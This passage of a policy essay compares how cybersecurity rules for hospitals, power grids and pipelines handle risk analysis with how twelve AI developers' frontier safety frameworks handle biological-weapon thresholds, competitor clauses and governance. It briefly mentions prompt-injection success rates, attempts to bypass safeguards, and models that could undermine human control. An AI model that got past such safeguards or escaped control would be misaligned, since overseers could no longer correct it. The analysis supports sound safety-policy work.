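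*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, a 2017 paper by Corey Angst and colleagues, followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a period with 938 breaches. It distinguished substantive adopters, which build security into daily work, from symbolic adopters, which acquire it largely to satisfy outsiders. Buying more security technology did not directly reduce breaches, and it was less effective at symbolic adopters than at substantive ones.

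The researchers inferred which hospitals were symbolic adopters from traits such as size, age and ownership, and did not observe how staff used the technology, so the distinction between symbolic adopters and other hospitals may partly reflect money or expertise. Still, symbolic adoption is a problem for both baseline safeguards and bespoke risk analysis. A hospital can buy a required product and leave it half-configured, or it can pay a consultant for a risk analysis that nobody reads, as the auditors found in some cases.

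### Change Healthcare and the missing second factor

In February 2024 intruders attacked UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Change Healthcare, a clearinghouse that passes claims between health care providers and insurers. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the intruders had used stolen login details on an application that gives staff remote access to their desktops. The application did not have multi-factor authentication, the control that blocked nearly all account takeovers in Microsoft's study.

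Witty estimated that the breach might involve data on a third of Americans. The company first counted 100 million people, and *HIPAA Isn't Enough* (Miller, 2025), a blog post for a security vendor, gives a later estimate of 190 million.

The Security Rule has required appropriate access controls since 2003, but it does not mention multi-factor authentication, so each organisation uses its risk analysis to decide which logins need it. Few cases are easier to decide than a remote login to a company that holds data on a large part of the population, and UnitedHealth had far more resources than the practices that did badly in the audits. The company either did not identify the danger in its risk analysis or had not acted on it. When HHS published its account in January 2025, it was still investigating whether Change Healthcare had broken the rule.

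The breach is a good argument for a rule that names multi-factor authentication, because a regulator could then treat a missing second factor as a violation without having to argue about what was "appropriate". It is weaker evidence that such a rule would have stopped the attack, because Heartland's assessors had certified the company while it was breaking several explicit requirements. An attacker needs only one login page without a second factor, so somebody would have to look for exceptions.

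### The 2025 proposal to name the controls

HHS proposed a new Security Rule in January 2025. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* sets out the main changes. The proposal would end the addressable category and make every listed safeguard mandatory. It would also expand the requirements for encryption and multi-factor authentication, and require organisations to keep a technology inventory and a network map. At least once a year, organisations would need written verification that their business associates use certain technical safeguards. They would still have to analyse their own risks, so the proposal corresponds to the "both" row of the break-even example.

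The inventory is an example of how HHS's thinking has changed. In 2003 the department decided not to require an inventory because it assumed that any organisation analysing its risks would have to list its equipment first. Its investigators have since found that many organisations have no such list. HHS also notes that plenty of voluntary guidance exists, including NIST's, but has concluded that it is not specific enough to get organisations to comply.

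The department received more than 4,700 comments. EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) summarises them from the point of view of companies that make electronic health record software. Most commenters supported the idea of requiring encryption, multi-factor authentication and divided networks. Their objections were mainly to the cost, the deadlines and the lack of exceptions:

- *Cost.* HHS estimated that a yearly compliance audit would take two hours. The association calculated that complying with the proposal would take a single software developer more than 12,700 hours, roughly six years of full-time work for one person.
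- *Scale.* The smallest practices may have nobody dedicated to security. The association wants organisations to concentrate on their highest-risk systems.
- *Scope.* If one part of a company handles patient data, the rule could cover the whole company.
- *Time.* Most requirements would apply 180 days after the rule took effect. Adding multi-factor authentication to every piece of technology could mean replacing equipment, and the association asks for at least 18 months for changes of that size.

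The estimate of two hours is hard to defend, and the last objection is persuasive. A hospital with old scanners that cannot run modern login software could not comply quickly at any reasonable price. But these problems do not require keeping the addressable category. A health rule could allow compensating controls, as the payment card standard does, and limit them to equipment that cannot meet the requirement. The scale objection is harder to answer. A small practice would struggle most to implement a long list of controls, but it is also the least likely to produce a good risk analysis. Cyber Essentials handled this by keeping to five controls.

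Another dispute is over how to keep a baseline up to date. The proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations". This wording lets the requirements change without a new rule, which matters because official advice on passwords has been wrong before. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) objects that the proposal neither defines nor names the sources. If two respectable bodies disagree, an organisation cannot know which to follow. CISA avoided this problem by publishing and updating a single list of exploited flaws, and HHS could avoid it by naming NIST as the source.

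HHS had planned to publish the final rule in May 2026. By July it had moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a long-term action. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) takes the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finish some version, but expects only the less controversial parts to survive. The EHR Association points out that the proposal fits poorly with the Trump administration's preference for deregulation, and that attacks on health care have continued during the delay.

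The date could easily slip again. HHS completed a separate update to HIPAA's privacy rules in November 2026, almost six years after proposing it (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). At the same pace, the security update would arrive in late 2030. Even if HHS publishes it in July 2027 and keeps the 180-day deadline, organisations would not have to comply until 2028. Meanwhile, the existing Security Rule still applies, so a clinic can decline to encrypt its data if it documents a good enough reason.

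## Power grids and pipelines: two regimes that changed approach

The HIPAA Security Rule applies to every hospital and clinic but leaves most of the safeguards up to them. By contrast, the first mandatory cybersecurity standards for the North American power grid listed the safeguards but let each utility judge whether it owned anything important enough to need them. Regulators later replaced that judgement with fixed criteria. The US pipeline regulator moved in the opposite direction, ordering specific measures in 2021 and letting operators propose their own a year later.

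### Utilities that found nothing critical

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US agency, can approve or reject them or order changes, but cannot write its own. FERC approved NERC's first eight Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards in January 2008, for a grid of about 1,600 entities, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Monitoring of Power Grid Cyber Security* (2011).

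Under the first standard, CIP-002, each utility devised its own risk assessment method and used it to list its critical assets, meaning facilities and equipment whose loss or damage would affect the reliability of the grid. The utility then listed the computer systems essential to those assets. The other seven standards, on matters such as staff training, access and recovery, applied only to the systems on the second list. A utility that found no critical assets was exempt from all seven.

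NERC then surveyed utilities about the second half of 2008. In *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*, a letter to the industry, NERC's chief security officer reported that 31% had identified a critical asset and 23% a critical computer system (Assante, 2009). Assante was not surprised by the low totals, because most smaller utilities own nothing of great importance to the grid. The figures for larger equipment were more worrying. Only 29% of generation owners and operators had identified a critical asset, as had fewer than 63% of the companies that own high-voltage transmission lines and substations.

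Assante thought utilities were using the wrong engineering test to decide which assets were critical. They design the grid to survive the failure of its most important single component, and by that test few components are critical. But an attacker can take over every device in one or more substations at once, and can misuse the equipment as well as switch it off. Assante suspected that utilities had started by assuming nothing was critical, then added assets to the critical list one by one. He suggested that they instead treat every asset as critical until they had shown otherwise.

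Cost is another possible explanation. Suppose, with invented figures, that securing a substation costs its owner $2 million and prevents expected losses from attacks of $500,000 for the owner and $5 million for customers and neighbouring utilities. The region as a whole would gain $3.5 million, but the owner is $1.5 million better off leaving the substation off its list. Similarly, an AI developer saves money by not concluding that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

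The survey results don't show which of these explanations is right. The survey may also have come too early, since generation owners had until December 2009 to comply. But FERC officials told the inspector general that later filings showed no significant improvement in reporting, even though NERC had published guidance on identifying critical assets by then. That makes misunderstanding less likely.

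Nobody outside a utility had to approve its list. FERC (2009) wrote that it had noticed this when it approved the standards and had directed NERC to add outside review, but it was still asking for that review in September 2011. The grid's experience is therefore good evidence against letting organisations decide, unchecked, whether rules apply to them, but weaker evidence against self-assessment that a regulator reviews.

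### Seventeen bright lines

NERC examined the methods of utilities of various sizes and concluded that these methods generally failed to identify all critical assets. In February 2011 it proposed replacing the methods with 17 fixed criteria, known as bright lines. For example, a power station counted as critical if it could generate at least 1,500 megawatts, and so did all transmission equipment operating at 500 kilovolts or more. FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2011) gives NERC's projections of the effect, based on industry surveys.

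| Type of asset | Critical by utilities' own methods | Critical by the fixed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Control centres | 425 | 553 |
| Substations at 500 kilovolts or more | 270 | 437 |
| Substations at 300 kilovolts or more | 50% | 70% |

On these figures, utilities had left out 167 of the 437 highest-voltage substations, or 38%. But the criteria identified fewer small generators than the utilities had, and still left out about 200 control centres. FERC asked whether a utility could still add an asset that the criteria missed.

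Some of the additional assets counted under the criteria may not have needed protection. FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012), the order approving the criteria, describes objections from two utilities. Hydro-Québec argued that voltage and megawatts do not measure how much the grid depends on an asset, and wanted the criteria used alongside utilities' own assessments. NV Energy argued that protecting some of the newly covered facilities would add little defence against a widespread attack. FERC replied that the additions included control centres, which clearly need protection.

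FERC's better argument was that utilities are connected, so a utility with a weak risk assessment method can endanger neighbours that assessed themselves strictly. The payment card industry has a similar weak-link problem. Fixed criteria are also easier for an auditor to check than hundreds of different risk assessment methods.

FERC was also concerned that a public threshold tells attackers which assets have no mandatory protection. The next version addressed this with tiers. FERC approved it in November 2013, before the 17 criteria were due to take effect, so nobody could compare the projections with what utilities would have done. In NERC's *CIP-002-8*, a later draft of the same standard, large control centres are high-impact, the biggest power stations and substations are medium-impact, and any other covered system is low-impact by default. A low-impact site still needs security awareness,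 control of physical and electronic access, and a plan for responding to incidents, so a utility can no longer escape the rules by finding that nothing it owns is critical.

The criterion for mid-sized substations now leaves so little to judgement that an auditor can check a classification with a map of the network. Each line between 200 and 299 kilovolts counts for 700 points, and each line between 300 and 499 kilovolts counts for 1,300. A substation is medium-impact if its lines total more than 3,000 points and it connects to at least three other substations. One that connects to three others through four 230-kilovolt lines scores 2,800 and is low-impact. A fifth 230-kilovolt line would raise its score to 3,500 and make it medium-impact.

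Such a rule is weak because it rates each site separately. Ghosh, a consultant at the engineering firm Black & Veatch, points out that "low impact" describes how well the grid would cope with losing a facility, not how likely an attack is to succeed. If five 400-megawatt power stations used the same flawed software for remote access, each would be well below the 1,500-megawatt threshold, but an attacker who exploited the flaw at all five could shut down 2,000 megawatts. Assante worried about this kind of simultaneous attack. The criteria partly deal with it, because a control centre that runs at least 1,500 megawatts of generation is medium-impact, but five stations with separate owners would all remain low-impact.

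Correcting which assets are covered also does not improve the safeguards themselves. The inspector general found that the original standards allowed six-character passwords, did not limit failed login attempts and did not require idle sessions to lock. The standards took at least 41 months to develop, approve and implement. The first requirements to take effect included paperwork such as recovery plans, while patching and malware protection came a year later. A FERC official explained that the aim had been to start with the requirements utilities could most easily apply.

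The inspector general's audit also compared the standards with best practice, and criticised them for requiring new passwords only once a year when common advice was every 30 to 90 days. NIST's old advice to reset passwords frequently later turned out badly, so the laxer password rule may have been better.

### The owners who could leave

Fixed criteria stop an owner from leaving an asset off a list, but the owner may be able to withdraw the asset instead. After a widespread blackout, operators restart the grid from blackstart units, generators that can start without outside power. The 17 criteria classified every blackstart unit in a restoration plan as critical, and early drafts of the next version rated these units medium-impact.

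NERC heard that owners might stop offering blackstart service to avoid the cost of compliance. One regional coordinator had reported a 25% fall in blackstart units because of the first version of the standards. NERC's committees agreed that numbers had fallen, but they also blamed environmental rules and other risks. The drafters moved the units to the low tier, reasoning that keeping them with less protection was better than losing them.

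A commentary, *CIP V3 vs V5 Blackstart is Low* (2012), presents the opposing view that blackstart units are all that is left when everything else has failed. That is a good reason to protect them better than ordinary generators of the same size. NERC replied that many of these units previously had no duties at all, and the earlier survey supports this. Of the 507 blackstart units that the 17 criteria identified as critical, 273 had no critical computer systems and so would not have needed the cyber safeguards.

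The 25% figure comes from one coordinator and isn't broken down by why owners withdrew. Still, it is more direct evidence than the 2009 survey that the cost of being covered changes what owners do. A regulator that wants both the service and the security may have to pay for the security or make the service compulsory.

### Colonial Pipeline and the measures of 2021

In May 2021 criminals used ransomware to attack Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the US East Coast. They hacked the company's business systems, according to FCW's *TSA revises cyber rules for pipelines* (2022). According to Nextgov's *TSA’s New Cybersecurity Rules for Pipelines to Be Kept on Need-to-Know Basis* (2021), the company shut down the pipeline to keep them from reaching its operational technology, the industrial equipment that controls pumps and valves. The shutdown lasted six days and caused regional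 petrol shortages.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security, had until then relied on voluntary guidelines. Later that month it issued a directive requiring about 100 operators to report cyber incidents, keep a security coordinator available at all hours, and compare their practices with TSA's guidelines within 30 days.

A second directive in July 2021 went much further. TSA kept the text confidential, but people who had seen it told CSO, a security news outlet, that it required antivirus software, multi-factor authentication, dividing networks into segments and changing all passwords. The deadlines ranged from 60 to 365 days.

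Some of these measures are much harder to apply to industrial equipment than to an office network. Suppose a pumping station has a 20-year-old controller whose password is written into the software that operates it. Changing the password means altering and testing that software, perhaps with the pumps stopped. The operator might do better to isolate the controller, as a shop can isolate its old tills under the payment card standard. The inspector general who audited the grid had noticed the same difficulty, but recommended handling exceptions case by case and keeping the stricter rule for everything else.

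TSA did let operators propose alternatives to the required measures, which were in effect compensating controls. The agency received more than 380 such requests, a number it called unprecedented, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2022). If the second directive covered the same 100 or so operators, that is an average of nearly four requests each.

Trade associations complained that TSA had consulted operators too little and that the measures ignored differences between companies' systems and could disrupt operations. Yet TSA reported that no operator had notified it of a disruption caused by the directive. This doesn't refute the complaints, because operators may have requested alternatives to the measures that would have caused trouble. Some may also have requested alternatives because they were cheaper. The number of requests is therefore evidence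 that the list fitted badly or was expensive, but it doesn't show how many of the measures were unworkable.

### From ordered measures to approved plans

TSA rewrote the second directive in July 2022 and described the new version as performance-based (TSA, 2022). Each operator now had to write an implementation plan explaining how it would achieve a set of outcomes, and TSA had to approve the plan.

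- *Access.* The 2021 directive ordered multi-factor authentication and new passwords. The 2022 version required controls that prevent unauthorised access to critical systems.
- *Detection.* The 2021 directive covered antivirus and other specific protections. The 2022 version required continuous monitoring and detection, with the details left to the plan.
- *Patching.* The 2022 version required prompt updates. Under the version in force from May 2025, operators apply patches according to their own documented, risk-based method, as Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025) summarises it.

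TSA and CISA both belong to the Department of Homeland Security, but their patching rules are very different. CISA gives federal agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, while a pipeline operator can set its own timetable if it can justify it to TSA. That flexibility makes sense where installing a patch might mean stopping the pumps, but less sense for the same company's email server.

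The label "performance-based" overstates the change, because the 2022 directive still required network segmentation, which is a measure rather than a result. The law firm Bracewell's *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Directive for Critical Pipeline and LNG Facilities* notes that a number of prescriptive requirements remained. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, most of the new approach is management-based, because the regulator checks a plan and its execution but doesn't measure how many attacks succeed.

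According to Data Protection Report's *TSA transitions to results-based approach in revised pipeline cybersecurity directive* (2022), each operator had to keep following the 2021 measures, along with any alternatives TSA had already accepted, until TSA approved the operator's plan.

The directives were emergency orders that lasted a year each, and TSA has kept renewing them. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, which would require certain pipeline and rail operators to manage cyber risk and certain bus operators to report incidents. The proposal had not replaced the directives by January 2026. According to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026), TSA then still required each operator it designated as critical to submit a plan for approval.

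### Fixing scope and fixing means

The two regimes moved in opposite directions, but on different issues. The grid's regulators took away utilities' power to decide what the rules covered (the scope), while the pipeline regulator gave operators more power to decide how to protect what was covered (the means).

| Regime | Who decides what is covered | Who chooses the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, original standards | Each utility | NERC |
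| Grid, fixed criteria | NERC | NERC |
| Pipelines, 2021 | TSA | TSA, with alternatives on request |
| Pipelines, from 2022 | TSA | Each operator, subject to TSA's approval |
| US health data | Federal law | Each organisation |

The two cases therefore don't prove that either prescriptive or flexible rules are better. A regulator could fix the scope of the rules while letting companies choose how to comply, and grid regulation is now moving slightly in that direction. In March 2026 FERC approved changes that make it easier for utilities to use virtualisation, which lets one physical machine run several separate virtual ones. Archer, a consultancy, interprets the changes as giving utilities more freedom in how they comply while expecting more justification from them. The changes take effect in April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards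 and Definitions* (2026).

Incentives also differ between the two questions. Under the original grid standards, a utility could reduce its duties to almost nothing through a careless or self-serving analysis that nobody had to approve. Under the 2022 pipeline directive, TSA could reject a plan because its analysis was careless, which left the operator with the full 2021 list. Relying on an organisation's own judgement is much safer when a bad analysis leaves it with more to do.

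That protection depends on whether TSA can recognise a bad plan. The Congressional Research Service reported that some industry analysts doubted the agency had enough staff with the right expertise. Reviewing about 100 complete plans may well be harder than reviewing 380 requests about single measures, because a reviewer has to consider what a plan leaves out. The US meat inspectors who lacked the expertise to evaluate safety plans had the same problem.

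### Compliance records but no count of attacks prevented

Neither regime appears to have public data on whether its change of approach reduced attacks, and the available evidence is about compliance. In the 2025 fiscal year, FERC's staff found that most of the procedures they audited met the grid standards, with some potential violations, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025). One lesson was that utilities should consider small, scattered generators, such as rooftop solar panels, when they rate their control centres, so classification still causes difficulty even with fixed criteria.

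There is less evidence for pipelines. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2023) concluded that the 2021 directives should strengthen operators' security if implemented, but that TSA had not ensured that every operator met the requirements on time. HSToday reports that TSA had no formal system for tracking progress. These findings concern the original directives, so they do not show whether approved plans work better. They do suggest that the first approach was never fairly tested, because required measures and deadlines are of limited use unless someone tracks compliance.

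A ransomware attack had prompted the directives, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in January 2024 that they did not align with leading practices against ransomware, according to ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog*.

Incident reports would be hard to use even if TSA published them. Operators had no federal duty to report until May 2021, so an increase after that date might only reflect better reporting. In May 2022, two months before it changed its approach to safeguards, TSA narrowed its definition of an incident. That change alone would reduce the number of reported incidents, and the drop could be mistaken for an effect of the new approach.

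Serious attacks are also too rare for a simple comparison of the old and new rules. Suppose that among 100 pipeline operators, one suffers a major disruption in an average year, and a new rule halves that rate. Over five years, there would be an average of five disruptions under the old rule and 2.5 under the new one. By chance, there would be five or more under the new rule about 11% of the time, and two or fewer under the old rule about 12% of the time. Unannounced security tests at a random sample of operators would provide useful evidence much sooner, because they don't require waiting for a real attack.

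## Twelve AI developers' frameworks compared

A US pipeline operator can write its own security plan, but TSA has to approve it. AI developers needed no one's approval for their first frontier safety frameworks, so the frameworks are good evidence of what bespoke risk analysis produces when companies decide for themselves how to do it. METR counts twelve companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

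In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, drew up 65 weighted criteria and scored all twelve companies on each. A company got 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

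The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18% and the mean about 19%.

| Dimension (each a quarter of the total) | Lowest | Median | Highest | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards) | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
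| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

The last column gives the score of a hypothetical developer that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median.

Governance has the highest combined score and the largest gap between that score and the median. G42 commits to yearly external audits, OpenAI's board can reverse management's decisions, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Other developers could copy these practices without any new science. Risk analysis has the lowest combined score. No developer stated what probability of severe harm it would accept, or set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. SaferAI's researchers suggest that governance practices exist but are not widely adopted, and that some methods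 for analysing AI risk may still have to be invented.

Scores for safeguards are similarly split. The highest score for protecting model weights from theft was 74%, compared with 40% for preventing misuse of a released model. Security teams can draw on decades of cybersecurity practice, which also makes their work easier to include in a baseline.

### What the percentages measure

The criteria come from aviation, nuclear power, finance and other high-risk industries, so the scores measure how closely a framework resembles those industries' risk management, not how many lives it protects. A developer could gain points for appointing a risk officer who changed nothing, or for having a capability threshold that was set dangerously high. The older industries developed their practices over decades, and SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational, so 34% is not a failing grade in the usual sense.

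SaferAI also scored companies' documents, not their conduct, so a company that doesn't follow its framework can score too high. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. A company with strict internal controls but a short framework would score too low. The auditors who graded clinics' risk analyses under HIPAA were similarly limited to paperwork.

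The ranking depends on what the assessor counts. SaferAI scored Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch, which looks at wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which it ranked third. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

The 54% figure probably makes improvement look slightly too easy. Taking the highest of twelve scores 65 times includes some generous marks as well as good practices. Sixteen of the highest scores came from outside the five leading developers, and a company with less capable models can promise more because it is less likely to have to follow through.

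These scores describe the 2025 frameworks. Several companies, including Anthropic, have since replaced theirs.

### Biological weapons in several wordings

Help with biological weapons is a good risk to compare because many developers cover it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that published thresholds were slight variations on one test: whether a model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat.

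Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May. OpenAI (2026) describes it as applying parts of the company's older Preparedness Framework to new legal requirements, and says the older document remains the foundation of its approach.

| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | People or groups with low to medium resources | Novices with a basic relevant technical background |
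| Help that counts | "Uplift" in Google's reference scenarios | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats |
| Compared with | A world without generative AI | Tools available in 2021 |
| Harm | "Severe scale", with a lower level for "significant" harm | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Before release | An internal body must accept the remaining risk, on the basis of a written safety case if the model has reached the higher level | The remaining risk must be at an acceptable level, with a documented justification |
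| Examples of safeguards | Monitoring, user verification, detecting and fixing ways round the safeguards | Monitoring after release, encrypted weights, approval by several people for access to them |

OpenAI also has a higher tier for a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could carry out the whole production process without human intervention. Once a model reaches this tier, the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

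Other developers use different wording. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft assesses whether a model gives "significant capability uplift" to someone seeking such a weapon. Meta derives the thresholds in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* from catastrophic outcomes, including chemical and biological ones. In a version of its framework since replaced, xAI (2025) planned to identify the critical steps in each major risk scenario and obstruct them with several layers of safeguards.

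Google classifies attackers by resources and OpenAI by expertise, so the two frameworks can assess the same model differently. A trained microbiologist with almost no money who wants to make a known pathogen fits Google's description. But OpenAI's middle tier is about novices, and its lowest tier includes models that lower barriers for experts, so a model that helps this person might reach only the lowest tier. A wealthy group with only basic training could fit OpenAI's description but not Google's. The difference may rarely change a decision, because a model that can help one of them would often help the other too.

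Defining the amount of help is a bigger problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch blog, argues that the biological threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. In an invented example, 10,000 novices try to make a weapon. Two would succeed with 2021 tools, and 20 would succeed with a new model. The model multiplies successes by ten but raises each novice's chance by only 0.18 percentage points. Developers could reasonably disagree about whether that increase is "meaningful" or negligible.

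Even a numerical threshold may not settle what a developer counts as severe harm. The *Preparedness Framework* defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the 50 deaths and $1 billion in OpenAI's newer document. OpenAI says the two documents serve different purposes and may use different definitions.

Google's wording has become less specific. Version 2.0 referred to particular kinds of help and weapon. Version 3.0 replaced these with "uplift in reference scenarios", which version 3.1 keeps. An outsider who does not know the scenarios cannot tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Version 3.1 added the lower level for significant harm, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses that model against both levels. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the lower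 level but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

### Which differences have a reason

Some of the frameworks differ because the developers' products differ. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *International AI Safety Report* that anyone can modify a model with published weights without the developer's oversight. User checks, account bans and monitoring don't work on a copy running on somebody else's computer. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to rely more on measures such as removing dangerous material from the training data, or else withhold the weights of its most capable models. If only one of two developers publishes weights, they should choose different safeguards even if they share a threat model and threshold, and a single list of deployment safeguards would suit one of them badly.

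Scale is another good reason for safeguards to differ. Google treats a small private trial as less risky than a public launch. A company whose models are far below any biological threshold also has less need for expensive safeguards, though it still has to test often enough to know when that changes.

Product differences do not explain why one company compares its models with 2021 tools and another with a world without generative AI, or why 50 deaths count as severe in one document and thousands in another. A pathogen is equally dangerous whichever chatbot helped to make it. Product differences also do not explain the range of scores for protecting model weights in 2025. Amazon and xAI both have servers, staff logins and weights worth stealing, but Amazon described its measures in almost three pages and named the encryption standards it used, while xAI wrote only that it had "implemented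 appropriate information security standards" and scored zero.

Some differences come from values. In a post about biology tests of its Grok models, SpaceXAI says that refusing routine and helpful biological work is as serious a risk as aiding malicious use, because refusals slow outbreak detection and other research. The concern is defensible, and a company that gives it so much weight will probably block fewer requests. But most of the people an engineered pathogen could kill are not the company's customers, so it is hard to see why the company alone should decide how to balance the two risks.

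Developers' decisions have differed less than the wording of their frameworks. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. The additions included enhanced security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring, according to Bengio and colleagues. Three separately written frameworks thus led to much the same response, which suggests that bespoke analysis can work at companies with large safety teams. It also suggests that a rule requiring those three kinds of safeguard for such models would have added little burden for these companies, while constraining any developer that would otherwise have released a similar model without them.

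### When a rival has no safeguards

Some frameworks let a developer do less if a competitor has already released a comparable model with weak safeguards, because the developer's model then adds little risk.

Google considers rivals' models after its own model reaches a capability threshold, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The biological threshold depends on how much a model helps compared with a world without generative AI, so a rival's release does not change whether a model has reached it. Google says that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if another public model has similar abilities and few safeguards. It can also accept weaker security for the weights than it recommends if that security matches what other developers use for similar models. Version 3.0 of Google's framework, from September 2025, allows low marginal risk relative to competitors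 to justify a release, which version 2.0 did not.

For models that might speed up AI research or undermine human control, Google's list of factors for judging deployment safeguards does not mention other companies' models. This omission makes sense because a rival's model without safeguards gives a terrorist an alternative, but it does not make a model that escapes Google's control any less dangerous.

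OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. The threshold in Meta's 2025 framework was itself comparative, because a model reached it only if it "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Taken literally, this wording could let two equally dangerous models from different companies each escape the threshold because of the other. Meta has since replaced that framework. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* still compares the model with others of similar ability, but that comparison does not itself permit weaker safeguards.

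To apply the earlier figures to these clauses, suppose two developers have equally capable models and attackers can use either. If both keep their safeguards, two of the 10,000 novices succeed, as they would have with 2021 tools. If one developer drops its safeguards, 20 succeed. If the second also drops its safeguards, the total rises only to 22, because most of the people it could help already had help. The second developer can truthfully say that it added very little risk. But if the first developer later restores its safeguards, the second is responsible for 18 extra successes without having changed anything. A competitor clause should therefore expire when the competitor's model becomes safer or is no longer available. Google says it may update its risk assessments after release, but its framework does not list a change in a rival's safeguards as a trigger.

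Once both developers have dropped their safeguards, neither gains much by restoring them first. If one developer restores them alone, that prevents two successes, while if both do, that prevents 20. A common minimum would solve this problem for every developer it covers. Google makes nearly the same argument when it says that its security recommendations will work only if the whole field adopts them.

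Baseline safeguards cannot do the same for published weights. Bengio and colleagues found in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Once anyone can download a model with a dangerous ability, nobody can recall it, and the marginal-risk argument becomes much stronger.

The clauses also require a developer to judge whether a rival's model is comparable and how weak its safeguards are. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing weapons evaluations are hard to compare because they differ in how they define non-experts, in their baselines and scoring, and in their rules for interpreting results. A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to resolve such doubts in its own favour.

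### Useful experiment or missing minimum

The frameworks may vary because developers in a young field are still finding out what works. The Frontier Model Forum argues that testing how much a model would help someone carry out a predefined threat scenario lets developers link the model's abilities to actual harm and set thresholds in steps. Companies that write their own scenarios may catch different dangers. The assessment of the twelve frameworks gives this view some support, because good ideas came from different developers. Naver, for example, promised to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, while most of the twelve gave no regular schedule.

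However, an experiment needs comparable results, and somebody has to copy what succeeds. Gupta and colleagues' finding suggests that the results are not comparable, and the gap between 18% and 54% suggests that little copying had happened by 2025. Developers could make their results more comparable without giving up their own threat models by each running one shared test, with the same definition of a novice and the same baseline tools, alongside whatever else they think necessary.

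Much of the variety may instead consist of missing basics. Seven of the twelve companies made no commitment to internal audit of their AI risk management, eight had no executive risk officer, and nine had nothing on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk. It is hard to see what anyone learns from omitting internal audit. OpenAI came second overall but was among the seven with no internal audit commitment, so a generally strong framework can still lack something basic. The ISO 27001 holders that met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls had similar gaps.

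This reading is more convincing for governance and ordinary security than for safeguards against misuse. Bengio and colleagues report important gaps in the evidence on how well technical safeguards work in real use, partly because models change quickly. Attackers given ten tries could get past models' defences against prompt injection, in which hidden or misleading instructions redirect a model, about half the time. A regulator that required one specific filter today could easily choose the wrong one. It could instead require some protection at each stage (training, release and monitoring after release) and let the developer choose the tools. Developers already combine safeguards in this way because any single one can fail.

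A minimum would also limit how far a company could weaken its own promises. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. SaferAI's researchers found no clear justification for these changes, or for Google DeepMind's move to vaguer thresholds between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Either company may have had good reasons or stricter internal practices, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had revised its framework because of something it had learned or was just weakening its commitments. Anthropic also removed an important commitment in its 2026 revision, but published a long explanation.

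## Anthropic's policy: from preset safety levels to argued cases

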